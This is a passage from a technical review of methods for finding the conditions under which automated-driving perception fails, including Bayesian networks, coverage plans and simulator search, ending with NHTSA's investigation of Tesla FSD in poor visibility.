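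Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ESCAPE*, planted misleading links in a classifier of cats and dogs, such as cages appearing mostly with cats. Eight of the 11 people who used their visual tool discovered the link between cages and cats, compared with two of the 11 who had only a table of errors and a list of pictures. Seven and one, respectively, found the link between grass and dogs. Hardly anyone in either group found the two weakest links. Visual tools can therefore help people notice a strong pattern without being told about it, but people would probably overlook a condition that raises the miss rate only slightly.

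### Conditions that the data lack

Slice discovery can find a factor missing from the engineers' list if the data contain enough examples and the language model can describe it. It can also measure the effect of a listed factor and test combinations of factors, because one sentence can describe several conditions. But testing requires images, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that failures with too few examples may stay hidden.

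In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, had GPT-5.5 propose risky conditions for pedestrian detection, including night, glare and pedestrians near vehicles. Of 1,000 road pictures, only two met the criterion for night and three the one for glare. Hüger then selected the 200 riskiest pictures by adding up a weight for each condition. None of the three glare pictures was selected, partly because glare was rare in the data and Hüger had therefore given it a low weight. GPT-5.5 had named the right condition, but three pictures were too few to show how glare affects the detector.

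One remedy is to look beyond the company's own data. Gao and colleagues had a language model suggest difficult conditions and searched a very large collection of web pictures for examples, while a person judged the results and refined the search. Users found that a commercial Google detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. However, few web pictures show a street through a car's own camera, so this method would probably still miss conditions such as low sun through a smeared windscreen.

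## Statistical models of named scene factors

Recordings from test vehicles often come with labels for the weather, the road and how much of each object the sensor could see. Engineers can use these labels to count how often a detector misses objects under each combination of conditions, without looking inside the network. In a 2021 conference paper, Adee and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern used such counts to search for new triggering conditions.

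### How the method flags a scene

The method uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of factors with an arrow from each factor to those it influences, and a table of probabilities for each factor. In the Bosch network, weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (a car partly outside the sensor's view) then affect whether the lidar system misses a car. The search works as follows:

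1. Experts draw the network.
2. Software fills in the tables from 80% of the data, chosen at random. The probability of a miss under given conditions is the number of cars missed under those conditions divided by the number of cars present.
3. For each car in the other 20%, the software looks up how probable the actual outcome was, whether a miss or a detection.
4. It converts this probability into a p-value, the share of training cars whose outcome was at least as improbable.
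5. It flags a scene if more than 5% of the cars in it have a p-value below 0.05.
6. Experts inspect the flagged scenes and either name a missing factor or put the result down to chance.
7. They add the factor to the network, relearn the tables and check whether the software now flags fewer scenes.

Many cars share the same probability, so the p-value is a range:

L / (M + 1) ≤ p ≤ (L + E + 1) / (M + 1)

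M is the number of training cars, L is the number with a less probable outcome, and E is the number with an equally probable one. If the range includes 0.05, the car counts as a fraction.

Suppose a network has only two factors, occlusion and rain, and 10,000 training cars give these invented figures:

| Conditions | Cars | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible, dry | 6,000 | 120 | 2% |
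| Fully visible, rain | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Partly hidden, dry | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| Partly hidden, rain | 500 | 150 | 30% |

In one test scene, the road is dry, all 20 cars are fully visible, and the lidar system misses eight of them. The table predicts 0.4 misses. Missing a visible car on a dry road is the least probable outcome in the training data, so L is 0, E is 120, and p is at most 121/10,001, or about 0.012. All eight misses count toward the scene's score, while the 12 detections add nothing because they are the most common outcome. The score of 8 exceeds the limit of 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the software flags the scene.

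Neither occlusion nor rain can explain the misses. The experts notice dense traffic in this scene and in several other flagged ones, so they have the training data labelled for traffic. Of the 6,000 visible cars on dry roads, 5,800 were in light traffic, and the system missed 40 of them (0.7%). The other 200 were in dense traffic, and it missed 80 of them (40%). A miss in dense traffic is therefore no longer a rare outcome. Since 590 training cars had a less probable outcome, p is at least 0.059, and the scene's score falls to 0.

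The formula ranks each outcome against those of all cars, so it treats most misses of partly hidden cars as rare too. If a dry scene has 20 partly hidden cars and the system misses four, exactly as the first table predicts, the scene still scores 3.7 and the software flags it. Experts will therefore see too many scenes with heavy occlusion, which could make traffic density look more important than it is. Comparing each scene's misses with the number the table predicts would avoid this problem.

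### What the experts found

The Bosch test car had four roof-mounted lidars and used a neural network to detect other cars. Most of the recordings were made on European highways. The paper reports about 20,000 labelled instances, but its separate counts for highways and urban roads add up to 200,508.

On average, the software flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. The experts looked at the random split that produced the most flagged scenes. They could suggest a new factor in 33 of the 62 scenes flagged for missed cars and found none in the other 29. Some unexplained scenes are expected, because an ordinary scene can be flagged by chance. In the invented example, a scene with 20 visible cars on a dry road has about a 6% chance of two or more misses, which is enough to flag it.

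The experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, in 20 scenes each. They also named how the data divided the road into lanes (13), vehicle activity (11), labelling errors (8), road type (7), cars loaded on a trailer (5), a neighbouring lane at a different height (3), construction (2) and a road divider (1).

They then retested three of these candidates and tried removing truncation from the network. The table shows how the number of flagged scenes changed.

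| Change to the network | Flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Type of road affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

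The experts considered the result for type of road inconclusive because only 863 of the instances came from urban roads.

Traffic density was new to this network, but Adee and colleagues mention it in their introduction as a possible influence on lidar, citing earlier work. A list of conditions is more likely to omit cars on a trailer, but they couldn't test that factor because the data had no label for it. They couldn't test construction or lane height for the same reason. The method therefore suggested several unlisted factors but confirmed only traffic density, which was already known.

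The search also depends on the training data lacking the rare condition and the test data containing it. A random split will usually put the condition in both parts, and the tables will then include its effect in their averages. Adee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating the random split. Testing on drives from a new city or season would probably suit the method better.

### From observed rates to causes

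Adding traffic density also changed the estimated effect of occlusion. Dense traffic hides cars behind one another, and in the revised network it also causes misses directly, so the miss rate among hidden cars mixes the two effects. Adee separated them in his thesis by calculating what the miss rate would be if the cars were hidden regardless of traffic. In one area of 20 by 10 metres, at least 50 metres from the test car, the observed miss rate for largely hidden cars was 79%, but the calculated rate was 95%. An engineer with a limit of 80% would have wrongly accepted the observed rate.

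Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, develop this kind of calculation further. In their example, weather affects both the brightness of a scene and a camera's miss rate. The camera misses 5.5% of objects overall but only 4.8% in bright scenes, so an engineer might decide to brighten every picture. But bright scenes are mostly sunny ones. To find the effect of brightness alone, the calculation keeps the weather as it is:

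P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ_w P(miss | bright, w) × P(w)

Here w is the weather, and "do" means that someone sets the brightness instead of observing it. The weather is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%, and the miss rates in bright scenes are 4%, 8% and 10.5%. Weighting the miss rates by these weather shares gives 0.024 + 0.024 + 0.0105 = 5.85%, which is worse than the overall rate. In the researchers' model, a brightening step based on the observed rates raises misses from 5.5% to 5.66%, and a shift towards medium brightness lowers them to 5.39%.

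The same calculation can be applied to combinations of conditions. In a second example, the system misses an object mainly when two sensors both miss it. Heavy occlusion makes a miss about 4 times as likely as no occlusion, and dense traffic makes it about 10 times as likely as light traffic. Together they make it 32 times as likely, because occlusion affects one sensor and traffic mainly affects the other. A cause tree would leave out the link between traffic and occlusion.

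Gansch and colleagues invented the numbers in both examples and left tests on real data to future work. The calculation also relies on a correct diagram. If dirt on the sensor affects both brightness and misses but the diagram omits it, the result will be wrong. Correcting a module's output in a simulator, as IRCA does, doesn't require a complete diagram of the scene.

Bayesian networks can also be used to reason from a failure back to its likely causes. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) converts a tree of causes for failed object detection into a network and reports probabilities of 59% for occlusion and 46% for adverse weather. Such a probability depends on how common a condition is as well as on how much it impairs detection, so daylight would also have a high probability if most driving happened by day.

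### How much data a rate needs

A risk argument needs the miss rate in each situation and the share of driving each situation makes up, which a fleet can help estimate. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, calculated miss rates for people in 10,000 pictures from BDD100K. Their detector, a version of YOLOv12, found 65% of people overall and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22 people.

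With so few people, the observed 23% is unreliable. Herd and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every situation:

expected rate = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

This gives 6/24 = 25% for fog at dawn or dusk. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the formula gives 1/3 instead of zero. The method also estimates the uncertainty of each figure, which is very high for the truck, so an engineer can tell situations where the detector is known to be poor from those that need more data.

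*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) shows how quickly the data run out. The study tested whether a lidar detector that meets a performance target under one condition still meets it under another. The target is that, on average, no more than a set share of the cars reported in a frame are wrong. The detector consists of four networks, and it discards a report if their estimates of the car's position differ too much or their confidence that the car exists is too low. Patel and Jung set the cut-off using nearby cars or clear weather, then applied it unchanged to distant cars or rain. They used KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings.

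Some cut-offs failed after the change. In one test with a limit of 10%, the average share of wrong detections under a cut-off chosen in clear weather rose from 9% to 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty scores separate right from wrong detections did not reflect this failure, since it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. With a limit of 1%, some cut-offs still met the target under the new condition, but they discarded at least 71% of the correct detections.

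These results treat every frame as independent evidence, although successive frames show the same cars on the same road. Counted by frame, the test reached a verdict in 168 of 240 cases. When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording once, only 5 verdicts remained, and none of them showed that a target had failed. The minimum number of independent recordings is:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − a)

Here, a is the limit and δ is the accepted probability of wrongly declaring the target met. With a limit of 1% and a δ of 2.5%, engineers need 368 recordings under the condition being tested, with no wrong detections in any of them. The study used 150 recordings from nuScenes, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

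The study tested no target for missed cars. Patel and Jung note that a safety argument would also need one, and that the same formula, with that target's own limit, gives the minimum number of recordings. The earlier counts may represent few separate recordings, since the 22 people in fog could come from a few pictures and the 863 urban instances at Bosch from a few drives. A company with a limit of 1% would need hundreds of separate recordings of low sun through a smeared windscreen, and it could start collecting them only after someone had thought of the condition.

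### Learning readable rules

Eight factors with four values each give 65,536 possible situations, most of which would have no data. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead used an algorithm to find a few broad groups. They ran the detector YOLOv5 on images from BDD100K and recorded eight attributes of each: weather, scene type, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, whether the image was blurry, and whether it was low in contrast.

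The algorithm goes through the pictures one at a time and adds each to the group with the most similar conditions, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group has a typical example and a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable". The rules are fuzzy, so a picture can belong to a group to varying degrees.

The algorithm sorted 6,127 pictures into ten groups, two of them unreliable. One was clear weather on a city street at night, with very low brightness and contrast. The other was an overcast city street by day, with a certain combination of brightness, contrast and clearness. Salvi and colleagues turned the groups into a readable operational design domain that allows clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather but excludes the two unreliable groups. An engineer can act on the night group at once, but the overcast group is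 harder to interpret because its brightness, contrast and clearness values don't explain why the detector fails there.

Salvi and colleagues also used the rules to calculate risk. They estimated that hazardous misses occur in about 23% of frames even in the permitted conditions. They multiplied this rate by the chance that a frame contains a stopped car ahead, which is 0.22% if there is one every 500 metres, and assumed that every such miss leads to a crash. The result is a crash in about 5 in 10,000 frames, which is far too high for a real car, but the calculation shows which figures would have to improve.

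Salvi and colleagues also used the rules to warn of errors on new pictures. They tested them on the 87% of 2,626 set-aside pictures that lay within the permitted domain. The paper's tables show a smaller gain in safety than other monitors achieved, although the abstract reports a larger one. The rules caught errors in 1.8% of pictures, compared with 20% for a monitor that guessed at random, and they caught none of the hazardous misses. They raised few false alarms, mainly because they seldom raised any alarm. Eight attributes of a scene may be too coarse to predict which pictures a detector gets wrong.

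### What the tables can't see

These models have advantages over explanations of the network. They work with a detector bought as a finished product, and they use its successes as well as its failures, whereas HUDD and SAFE use only failures. They can also record fog and darkness as ordinary table entries, while both are hard to locate on a heatmap. Most importantly, the models give rates, such as how often a car will miss a pedestrian, which an engineer can't get from a heatmap or a concept vector.

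But a table contains only the factors that someone has recorded. Herd and colleagues state that their overall figure does not account for conditions nobody has encountered or conceived of. In the earlier example, the detector misses pedestrians with umbrellas six times as often as other pedestrians. A table without a column for umbrellas would show only a miss rate of 5.25%, which would not look unusual.

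The Bosch method can get past this limitation because experts look at the flagged scenes directly. But its scoring rule favours conditions that affect many objects. In a scene with 20 or more people, missing one person with an umbrella can't push the score above the threshold. Heatmap clusters may instead favour local causes, so the two methods could complement each other.

The experts must also recognise the cause when they see it. They could spot cars on a trailer, but they would probably not spot a detector's reliance on crosswalks from a scene where it failed. Attribution or concept analysis of the flagged scenes might help them find such causes. Once someone had labelled the new factor, the tables could supply the rate.

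## Systematic search over scenarios

A statistical model has no data on a condition that no car has recorded, but engineers can create such conditions on a test track or in a simulator. They can derive a list of conditions from how the sensors and software work and test each one, or they can let an algorithm adjust a simulated scene until the system fails.

### Deriving conditions from how sensors work

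In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) derived such a list from an ontology, a structured catalogue of things, their properties and their relations. They applied the method to a self-driving road sweeper with a front camera that recognises pedestrians and cyclists and two lidars that detect kerbs and other obstacles.

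Their catalogue of possible causes covers objects the vehicle must respond to (such as pedestrians and cartons), things it should ignore (such as leaves) and conditions that change the whole scene (such as rain). A second catalogue divides perception into stages. For a lidar, the laser pulse leaves the sensor, travels through the air, reflects off an object and returns, and then software recognises the object. The method works as follows:

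1. The engineers choose a possible cause and a stage that it could affect.
2. They assume the worst plausible value of each property and rate how much it would harm that stage.
3. They turn the harmful effects into conditions, adding relations such as one object hiding another.
4. They rate each condition's likelihood and severity in four classes.

For example, the worst surface material for an obstacle reflects hardly any laser light, so the returning signal is much weaker. The resulting condition is "a carton made of low-reflective material on the road".

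Seven causes, including pedestrians, litter, rain and light, yielded 87 conditions. Xing and colleagues staged 20 typical ones with real objects on a campus road.

| Result | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar; a thin rod sticking out over the road |
| Risky manoeuvre | 6 | Strong sun behind a pedestrian at nightfall; traffic barrels in front of a pedestrian's legs |
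| Hesitant braking | 5 | An umbrella in front of a pedestrian's head; water droplets on the camera |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 | A billboard with a picture of a person |
| No effect | 5 | A streetlamp behind a pedestrian at night; the low-reflective carton |

Fifteen of the 20 conditions affected the sweeper, and eight led to risky behaviour. In the risky manoeuvres, the camera failed to recognise the pedestrian and the lidar reported a stationary obstacle, so the sweeper tried to steer around the person instead of stopping.

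The predictions were right more often for the camera, where 12 of 13 conditions had an effect, than for the lidars, where three of seven did. This is surprising, because Xing and colleagues considered it impractical to analyse the recognition software theoretically and reasoned only from general features such as shape and colour. Perhaps this camera software was easy to disrupt.

Some of the results may be due to chance. A pedestrian with barrels in front of their legs led to a risky manoeuvre, but one who also wore clothes the colour of the barrels led only to hesitation, although the second pedestrian should have been harder to see. The paper gives one verdict per condition and no miss rates, so an engineer would want to repeat the runs.

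The list includes low sun, umbrellas and hidden legs, and the researchers derived all of them without a heatmap, a concept vector or a recorded failure. But the method covers only what is in its catalogue. The entry for vehicles lists cars, minibuses, buses, trucks and motorcycles, so electric scooters would appear only if someone added them. Li and colleagues' agent found that a detector relies on crosswalks, which reasoning about sensors would not have suggested. Wan has since built a tool that generates conditions automatically from an ontology, which saves labour but depends on the catalogue in the same way.

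### The arithmetic of coverage

Testing conditions one at a time leaves out their combinations, which multiply quickly. Ten factors with four levels each, such as four heights of the sun and four amounts of dirt on the windscreen, give:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations

Ten factors with four levels each have 4^10, or about a million, combinations, and at a minute per test a simulator would need two years to run them all. Pairwise coverage requires far fewer tests, because each level of a factor only has to occur at least once with each level of every other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 in total. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 of these combinations, which means the plan needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests. Sixteen would be enough only if no combination occurred twice, which is impossible with more than five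 four-level factors, so in practice the plan has a few dozen tests.

*ComOpT* (2021) illustrates how software builds such a plan. If the first scenario is a sunny day, driving straight ahead on a straight road, the second might be rain, a U-turn and a T-junction, because all three of its pairs are new. The software also excludes impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a road without a junction. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), this approach found many failures in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that finding the smallest possible plan is computationally very hard in general, so the software usually produces a good plan that may not be the smallest.

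Pairwise coverage leaves out most larger combinations. The table shows how many a plan with 30 tests can cover at best.

| Factors combined | Combinations of levels | Most that 30 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | All |
| 3 | 7,680 | 3,600 (47%) |
| 4 | 53,760 | 6,300 (12%) |

If a detector misses pedestrians only when the sun is low, the windscreen is smeared and the pedestrian's coat is dark, the test plan is more likely than not to omit that combination. It can also miss effects that occur between the values it tests. For example, a plan that tests the sun at 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees skips 5 degrees, where the glare might be worst. And if a combination causes a miss on one approach in twenty, a single run will usually pass.

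*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of software failures. That figure comes from software in general and might not hold for a pedestrian detector, because a neural network's error rate may depend on many properties of an image at once.

Pairwise coverage also does not measure how often a failure occurs. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes such coverage criteria as a practical substitute for a statistical argument, which would need far more scenarios than anyone can run.

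### Steering a simulator towards failures

A search algorithm uses the result of each test to choose the next, unlike a coverage plan, which fixes the tests in advance. Genetic algorithms are a common choice, and SEDE used them to find simulated faces. In *SimFusion* (2026), the algorithm scores each scenario by how close the car came to a failure, varies the scenarios that came closest, and finally returns every scenario in which the car failed.

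The score has to show whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.8 when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon and 0.6 when it is at 12 degrees. The algorithm can use this drop to try a lower sun next, which it couldn't do if both results were recorded only as "detected". According to *Dynasto* (2026), a genetic algorithm is practical because it can handle continuous values such as speed together with discrete ones such as the lane, and it doesn't need to know how a small change in a setting would change the score. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) combines a coverage plan for the discrete settings with a search over the continuous ones.

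The best algorithm depends on the task. *DreamTest* (2026) compared three ways of choosing 50 scenarios for testing learned control systems, using fast learned models to predict outcomes. On a parking task, hill climbing, which improves a scenario in small steps, found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 10.1 for a genetic algorithm and 6.6 for ranking candidates. On DonkeyCar, a small driving robot, ranking found the most, 12.2, while the other two found fewer than five because they used much of their budget on failures already known. Random testing found fewer than one on either task.

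### Looking for likely failures in rain

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A search that only maximises damage tends to find implausible scenarios, such as a storm that blinds every sensor. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied adaptive stress testing to lidar perception in *How Do We Fail?*.

Their software goes through a recorded drive step by step and adds a disturbance to the laser points at each step. It receives a reward R for each disturbance a:

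- R = 0 if the perception system has failed
- R = log p(a) if the drive continues, where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance
- R = −α, a large penalty, if the drive ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence of disturbances with the highest total is the most probable one that ends in a failure. The software looks for this sequence with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and more often tries the branches that have scored well.

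In a simple demonstration, each laser point on one car had a 10% chance of disappearing. Every missing point made a sequence nine times less likely (0.1 / 0.9), so the search favoured removing few points. The search found that removing 15 points from the front of the car at a single moment made the detector reverse its estimate of the car's heading. The system then predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction.

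The main experiment used 123 recordings of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, all in clear weather. A physical model of rain removed some laser points, shifted others and added false reflections. The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than two metres, or mispredicted its future position by more than 15 metres. The search ran for up to 2,000 iterations per recording. The researchers compared it with random search, with the same number of iterations, and with an attack that removed the points most important to the detector, ranked much as in a saliency map.

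| Method | Recordings with a failure | Average time per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing, heavy rain | 51.2% | 90 minutes |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 60 minutes |
| Adaptive stress testing, lighter rain | 31.7% | Not given separately |
| Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% | Not given separately |
| Removing the most important points | 69.1% | 200 minutes |

In heavy rain, the search found failures in twice as many recordings as random search, although it took 50% longer. The attack on important points found failures in the most recordings, but it removed points in a pattern that rain would be unlikely to produce. It found no wrong predictions of movement because it usually made the system miss the vehicle entirely.

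One of the failures would be hard to foresee from a list. A car in the next lane pulled away in a straight line, but the simulated rain made it appear to turn into the test car's path, which could cause needless hard braking. Rain was already on the list, since Delecki and colleagues chose the rain model and its intensities, but the search revealed this particular effect. It did not measure how often the effect occurs. A failure in 51.2% of recordings means that, for each of those recordings, at least one of up to 2,000 attempts produced a failure, so most drives through the same rain might still go well.

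### A deer that the simulator happened to include

In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) searched for perception failures in Apollo 7.0, a complete driving system. Their software repeatedly changed a simulated street by adding, removing, moving or turning an obstacle, swapping two obstacles, or changing a speed. It ran 1,200 five-second rounds, and the researchers extended the most suspicious ones to 45 seconds to see what the car would do.

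Eleven rounds ended badly, eight of them in collisions. In one collision, the car turned left and hit a deer that its perception system had missed throughout the turn. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of ordinary height, the car did not crash, which linked the failure to the deer. In another collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of the frames over four seconds, and detection became reliable only in the last half second, too late to stop.

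The search found this failure without an earlier report of a missed deer, but only because the simulator came with a model of a deer. It also came with models of one turkey, 11 pedestrians and five vehicles.

Pham and colleagues also tried to guide the search with the network's neuron activations. In three quarters of the rounds, the software kept a new scene if it activated neurons that the previous scene had not. In the other rounds, it kept scenes in which Apollo missed more obstacles. Activating more neurons did not lead to more missed obstacles, so unusual activity in a network is not necessarily a sign of failure.

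### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can suggest hazards such as deer, wheelchairs and glare without being given a list, so it might extend a search beyond the engineers' own ideas. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a scenario generator of this kind, built at the University of York, that runs on a single laptop. One language model writes scenarios from a description of the system under test, its environment and its safety requirements. A second model criticises the scenarios, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the system under test succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or completes too little of its task, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it tries a different kind of scenario.

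Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. They generated 512 scenarios with the language models and 512 with each of two random methods. The language models' scenarios led to more collisions and fewer successful runs than either random set.

The researchers then grouped the models' written descriptions by theme and matched them to the terms of ISO 21448. For example, two of the three worst scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and in one of them the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs. The report lists the cluster as the triggering condition, a route planner that gets stuck as the weakness, and freezing or moving back and forth as the unsafe behaviour. According to the researchers, this moves the scenario from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous).

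That conclusion needs another test because the language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, whereas the random methods varied both numbers. The robot might have struggled because the room was full, regardless of where the obstacles stood. Comparing the models' scenarios with random ones that all have ten obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much the layouts contributed, and spreading out the cluster would show whether it caused the collisions. The descriptions alone are not a reliable guide, because the scenario with the highest reward was described as having obstacles "in strategic positions to block the most direct routes", but the robot completed it every time without a collision.

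The format also limited what the models could propose. A scenario could specify only the positions, sizes and angles of obstacles and the arrangement of tiles, and the software checked for any field that the format did not define. A model therefore could not specify glare, for example. Hodge and colleagues note that the format could include weather and scenery. Testing a pedestrian detector would require both, and the simulator would have to render them faithfully.

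### Attribution as a guide for the search

Explanation methods can also guide a search. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested this on a small rover that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a track. The search places up to ten circular patches of noise on the camera image to change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels.

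To guide it, the researchers used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up how the output responds as the picture changes from black to its full brightness. They computed the map for 51 representative images and summed the absolute scores at each pixel:

Hᵢⱼ = Σₓ | IG(x)ᵢⱼ |

The search then placed patches more often where H was high, but still tried other places. Each version of the search ran 30 times with 1,000 iterations. With attribution, a median of 70% of the resulting noise patterns made the simulated rover leave the track. Without attribution, the same search reached 57.5%, and a version that optimised for one image at a time reached 50%.

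Attribution thus improved the search without recorded failures or a person to interpret a heatmap. It found better places for the noise, but it did not find a new kind of disturbance because the researchers had chosen noise patches in advance. Engineers could use the same kind of map to estimate where dirt on a road car's windscreen would do the most harm.

### From simulated sensors to real ones

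Sohail and colleagues also ran 60 of their tests on the physical rover. The rover failed in 95% of the tests where the simulation predicted a failure, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the rover's failures. The researchers chose the tests to include both failures and successes in simulation, so these rates may not hold for other tests. Still, they suggest that simulated failures are worth investigating, but that success in simulation is weak evidence of safety.

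*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator is too benign to reveal a real failure, from false alarms, when a failure occurs only in the simulator. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one kind of outcome, such as both sensor data and the car's behaviour, and even those don't necessarily show which differences change the result of a test.

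The gap matters especially for perception. Engineers from several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that lighting, shadows and sensor effects are costly or difficult to simulate, and that a simulator good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. According to *VisionSIM* (2026), most simulators leave out effects such as the blur in a real camera's image when the scene moves during a long exposure, and the phantom obstacles that some lidars can report in front of highly reflective objects. If the simulator models an ideal camera and a noiseless lidar, no search can find the failures these effects cause. The simulator that Pham and colleagues used could not supply Apollo with radar data, so a car with working radar might have stopped for the deer.

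The sensor seems to account for much of the difference between simulated and real data. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared vehicle detection in simulated copies of real junctions with detection in nuScenes. Performance dropped from one to the other, more because of the sensor data than because of the surroundings. But similar gaps appear between real datasets recorded with different cars and sensors, so a test on another company's recordings has a milder form of the same problem.

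A search can save computing time by using a realistic simulator only where a faster one may give a different result. *SimFusion* trains a model to predict whether the two simulators will agree about a scenario. If the model predicts agreement with high confidence, the search uses the fast simulator, and otherwise it uses the realistic one. This can't correct an error that both simulators share. If neither simulates how a smear on the windscreen scatters low sunlight, the detector will appear to cope in both, and engineers will discover the failure only by driving towards the sun on a test track with a smeared windscreen.

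## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Customers also drive towards the sun with smeared windscreens, far more often than test drivers do. Their cars encounter such conditions whether or not anyone has listed, photographed or simulated them. Two American cases show what engineers can learn from cars on the road, and how late they can learn it: a federal investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility, and Waymo's recalls of robotaxis that drove into closed freeway lanes.

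### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) drives the car under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other traffic. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes. The crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one crash the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury.

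On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the American site Electrek, reports that about 3.2 million vehicles are under investigation. NHTSA's summaries give 2.41 million, but cover only model years up to 2024.

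Tesla began to give up radar in mid-2021 and then added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage of its investigation. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

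In ISO 21448's terms, these crashes involve two output insufficiencies. The perception software failed to detect a vehicle, and the software meant to detect a poor camera view did not do so in time. The second failure matters as much as the first because a supervised system depends on the driver to prevent the collision, and a driver who gets no warning may not know that the cameras' view is poor.

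Glare was already a known problem, and Tesla had written software for degraded visibility years before the investigation. In the terms used at the start, glare is therefore a listed factor with an unmeasured effect, and the late warnings suggest that Tesla underestimated that effect. But NHTSA has not yet decided whether the cars have a defect, and Tesla may have known more than the crashes imply. The papers it gave NHTSA include an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. If Tesla's engineers had already measured the effect, the crashes were new evidence only to people outside the company.

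The evidence also came late. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation software the next day. An engineer who had measured the effect of glare on a test track could have started that work before the crash.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed, but apparently would have made no difference in the other six. One reason could be that "reduced visibility" covers several triggering conditions. Dust hides a car evenly, while glare can wash out one part of the picture, and software that detects one may not detect the other. Another reason could be that a warning would have come too late for the driver to act. NHTSA's summary doesn't describe the incidents in enough detail to tell.

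### Measurements that the regulator requested

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), are the measurements that an engineer would need for a safety argument under ISO 21448:

- the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
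- the time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, and until it alerts the driver
- the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the training, validation and test data for the degradation software
- how often that software was right and wrong, counting missed conditions and false alarms separately
- the distance driven each month with FSD, with other assistance functions and by hand

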